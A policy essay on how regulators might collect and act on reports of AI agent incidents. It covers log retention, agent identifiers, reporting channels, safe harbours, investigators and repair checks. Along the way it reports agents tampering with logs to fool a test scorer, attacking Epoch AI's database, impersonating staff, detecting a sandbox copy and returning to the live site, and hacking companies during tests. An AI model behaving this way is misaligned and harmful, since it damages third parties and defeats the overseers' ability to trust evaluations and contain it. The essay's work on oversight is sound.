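SAFE, a proposed framework supported by more than 120 organisations, lists nine kinds of evidence that companies should preserve after an incident. These include the agent's instructions, its use of other software, its identity and permissions, and any human approvals. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* reasonably objects that institutions can miss an event that leaves none of the listed evidence. A regulator should therefore treat the list as a minimum and never accept missing logs as a reason not to report.

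Developers must also protect logs from the agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators in the METR review, wrote in a summary that the agents had tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the software that scored their test. The safest copy is one the agents have no permission to change.

The volume of evidence is another difficulty. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. One person spending ten seconds on each would need nearly 200 hours to look through them. Investigators therefore need searchable logs and probably software to help read them.

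Developers can't keep every log forever, because storage costs money and agents' logs may contain customers' private documents. But Anthropic took more than two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a developer that deleted logs after 30 days could lose the evidence of an incident before noticing it. A sensible compromise would be to keep agent logs for six months, and those related to an incident for the code's five years.

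### Whose agent was it?

Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI came forward. One remedy is to attach an identifier, like a car's number plate, to every request an agent sends to an outside website. The developer would keep a record linking each identifier to a model version and a task.

An incident in October 2026 shows why the agent must not control its own identifier. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a small firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for non-existent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They tried to attack its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title.

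An agent that impersonates people might also remove or forge its identifier, so the developer's network should add the identifier after the request leaves the agent. As a backup, a victim could send the regulator the time and network address of an attack, and the regulator could require developers to search their logs for a match. Neither method would help much with an open model running on an attacker's own computer.

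### Which lists can reveal missing reports?

A regulator can't tell from developers' reports alone how many incidents went unreported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other organisations and individuals could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a separate, simple reporting system. One national authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies could adapt to their fields.

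This hybrid is meant to fill gaps, but a regulator could also use each channel to check the others. Some independent sources already exist. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

| Source | What exists today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Affected companies | Individual public accounts, such as Hugging Face's and Epoch AI's | Victims may not notice an attack or know that AI was involved |
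| Independent evaluators | METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | Outsiders see only part of what happens inside a company |
| News collections | The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor | They miss most incidents |
| Users | California's reporting portal, and the channels that signatories of the EU code must provide | The reports are not public |
| Employees | Legal protection for whistleblowers in California, but no public list | Few employees may know about an incident |
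| Cloud companies | Their own logs; no shared list appears to exist | The state laws don't require them to report |

Notices under state data-breach laws are another source, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the attacks by rogue agents exposed no personal data.

Suppose that 40 companies tell a regulator that AI agents broke into their systems, and developers have reported 28 of those cases, or 70 percent. If 15 of the victims knew about the break-in only because the developer had told them, those cases can't be used to check whether developers report. Developers reported 13 of the remaining 25 cases, or 52 percent. A capture-recapture estimate would need the same adjustment.

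The regulator can also learn from each case that a developer failed to report, by asking whether the developer missed the event, misunderstood the rule or decided not to report it. Signatories of the EU code have less excuse for missing an event, because they promise to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models.

Such discoveries now depend largely on chance. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) adds that AI companies disclosed some other incidents only after independent researchers found them.

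Trajectory and Epoch, by contrast, published separate accounts of their incident on the same day, although no law required them to. Neely believes that each was open because it knew the other would publish. He acknowledges that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had their reputations to consider. Still, a company has less reason to leave out an embarrassing fact if the victim is likely to reveal it.

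### Penalties or safe harbour?

A simple calculation shows how fines, safe harbours and independent lists can work together. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer an amount *R* in lawsuits and lost customers. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability *q* that someone will discover the incident anyway. The developer would then pay *R* plus a fine *F* for concealment. Reporting is the cheaper choice if:

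R < q(R + F), or F > R(1 − q) ÷ q

If *R* is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the fine must exceed $90 million. California's maximum is $1 million. If independent lists raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, any fine above $10 million would be enough. A safe harbour that halved the cost to companies that reported honestly would reduce the fine needed at a 10 percent chance of discovery from $90 million to $40 million.

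The figures are invented, and neither fines nor promises will help much if a developer doesn't notice an incident. But a regulator that relies on fines alone will need either very large fines or a good chance of catching developers who hide incidents.

Supporters of a safe harbour have a strong argument that it would improve the quality of reports as well as increase their number. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That information could prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it against the company. Without protection, a developer may comply with the law by filing a report so vague that nobody can learn from it.

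Opponents of immunity can reply that a company should not escape responsibility by reporting an incident. Victims may need the report to prove their case, and a developer that expects protection may spend less on prevention. According to Fischer and Presta, American computer-crime law already makes it difficult to prosecute companies when an AI agent acts by itself, because prosecutors must prove intentional access without authorisation. Broad immunity would weaken accountability further.

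The best compromise is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes. A regulator would not fine a developer for what it disclosed promptly and truthfully, and a plaintiff could not use the report itself as evidence. But a victim could still sue and obtain the underlying logs. A developer would lose the protection if it filed late, lied or failed to make the fixes it promised.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes legal safe harbours. For a voluntary system, it suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back gradually if they took part in good faith. This would give them a financial reason to report even without a law. But someone would have to decide whether a developer that reported nothing was acting in good faith, which again requires an independent list of incidents.

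The US government is moving towards safe harbours for cyber incidents in general. A White House memo of 7 December 2026 gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce companies' liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The memo concerns incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, so it would complement compulsory AI reporting.

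Nobody appears to have measured how much a safe harbour would increase AI reporting, so GovAI is right to recommend a pilot. The regulator should check whether developers reported a larger share of the incidents on independent lists, and whether more of their reports explained the cause, because a rise in the number of reports would not prove that the safe harbour had worked.

### Who should investigate?

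The METR review shows how useful outside investigators can be, and how much they depend on the company if they have no legal powers. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They documented a far larger attack than people had believed, although OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. OpenAI had also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

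But OpenAI invited the investigators and defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July, and they focused mostly on that week. A similar limit at Texas City would have excluded the eight earlier releases and the 1999 budget cuts. An independent investigator should be able to choose the period, demand records and question staff, even if the company objects.

The main argument for letting regulators investigate is that they already have some of these powers. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. A body that relied on cooperation might have had to accept the disclosure. A regulator can also order changes as soon as it finds a danger. And a small state may not be able to afford a second expert agency to investigate.

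Employees may speak more freely to a separate body that cannot fine their employer. A regulator may also have contributed to the failure by writing a weak rule or ignoring a warning, in which case it would be investigating itself. The CSB has been able to criticise both OSHA and the EPA. Dixon and Frase recommend a similar independent board for AI, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to support independent assessments.

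A separate investigator is the better choice for the most serious incidents, provided that the regulator must respond to its recommendations. Without that requirement, some recommendations could stay open for years, as some of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's have. An AI law could give the regulator 90 days to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The regulator would still investigate ordinary violations itself.

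Finding independent staff may be difficult because few people have the expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that one writer of their report on California's law has moved to the state office that receives incident reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. An investigation board would need rules to keep people from investigating their recent employers.

### Which reports need attention first?

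The Frontier Model Forum opposes broad mandatory reporting. It argues that too many minor reports would make the serious ones harder to spot, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It wants companies to share most near misses and early warning signs voluntarily, and fears that a broad reporting duty would discourage them from doing so.

In March 2025 the forum's members agreed to voluntarily share information on weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. They may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures. Companies outside the group don't receive the information.

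The forum is right about precise definitions, but its case for leaving near misses to voluntary channels is weaker. In 2026, companies often disclosed their agents' actions weeks or months late, and a voluntary channel lets each company decide which of its failures others hear about. Requiring near-miss reports also may not produce as many as feared. The CSB told companies to report when in doubt, and still received far fewer reports than it expected. Automatic logs could produce a very large number of near-miss reports, but reporting the minor ones as quarterly counts would keep the volume manageable.

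The forum also doesn't want sharing information with other companies to trigger a duty to report. A law could grant this exemption for general warnings about a weakness. But if an agent has already broken into someone's system, the developer should have to report the break-in no matter whom else it has told.

Even with good triggers, the regulator will have to sort what it receives. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify this sorting as one of the early decisions that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. A regulator could ask the following questions in order:

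- Is the event still happening, or could it happen again today? If so, alert the people who can stop it.
- Could other developers have the same weakness? If so, warn them before the investigation is finished.
- Was the harm serious, or is the cause still unknown? If so, consider an investigation.

The remaining reports can go into the database for later analysis. If an office received 1,000 reports a month and spent 15 minutes sorting each, the work would take 250 hours a month, which two full-time employees could handle. If it spent four hours on every report, it would need about 25 employees.

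Quick sorting will produce mistakes, so staff should also read a random sample of the low-priority reports in full. If there are 900 low-priority reports and 2 of the 50 sampled turn out to be serious, the whole group probably contains about 36 serious reports, and the office should change how it sorts reports.

### What should the public see?

Security and trade secrets are good reasons to keep parts of a report confidential. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help attackers if other companies had the same weakness. It could also reveal the abilities of an unreleased model. The main model in the Hugging Face breach, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. Developers may also write less candidly if they expect journalists to read the full report.

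Secrecy has drawbacks too. Other developers can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and outsiders can't point out mistakes like the false reports of deaths that researchers found in the RMP filings. Victims also need to know what happened so they can check their own systems for damage.

A regulator can restrict some types of information and release others in stages. Congress drew a similar line by type when it restricted access to worst-case chemical scenarios but not accident histories. SAFE offers a possible timetable for the stages. According to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, companies would notify the affected organisation immediately, file a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days and report on repairs within 90 days. The preliminary findings could name the developer and give the date, the type of event and the harm.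 Technical details could wait until developers had fixed the weakness.

Someone other than the developer should judge what to withhold. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted no information important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than relying on OpenAI to judge its own redactions.

### What can a small developer afford?

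Some of the work of reporting is the same whatever a company's size, so it burdens small companies more. Some small chemical companies spent 200 hours on their first RMP filings. That is about 1 percent of a ten-person company's working hours for a year, but only 0.01 percent of a 1,000-person company's. A small developer may also have no lawyer and nobody on duty at weekends. If the requirements are too demanding, some useful companies may never start.

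But a small company's agent can do as much damage as a large company's. Trajectory's account of its failed test mentions a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, a problem more likely at a firm with few people to take over.

The first notice should therefore be compulsory for registered companies of every size, because it takes little work. Small developers could get more time to write the full report and help from the regulator's staff. Fines and bonds should depend on revenue. The Frontier Model Forum calls for companies to help write the definitions. Regulators should include small companies in that work, since all six of the forum's members are large enough to employ specialists.

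### Checking the repair

A developer's repair plan should name the change, the person responsible and the deadline. The regulator then needs evidence that the change works, because a written assurance is not enough. In the Trajectory incident, the firm noticed that its agents were attacking Epoch's website and redirected them to a local copy. That would have looked like a successful repair on a form, but the agents twice worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's network address and went back.

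The regulator should ask the developer to recreate the conditions that led to the incident, in a secure environment, and show that the new safeguard works. For the most serious incidents, an outside evaluator should run the test. If the safeguard fails, the developer should try a different one and update its report before resuming the work that caused the incident.

The lessons also need to reach companies that test models for developers. Gemini's attacks happened during an outside laboratory's test, and Trajectory is an evaluation firm. Epoch has proposed that such firms, at a minimum, obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards. A regulator could send these firms the same warnings it sends developers.

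Finally, the regulator should publish a list of overdue repairs, without details that would help an attacker, much as the CSB publishes the status of its recommendations.
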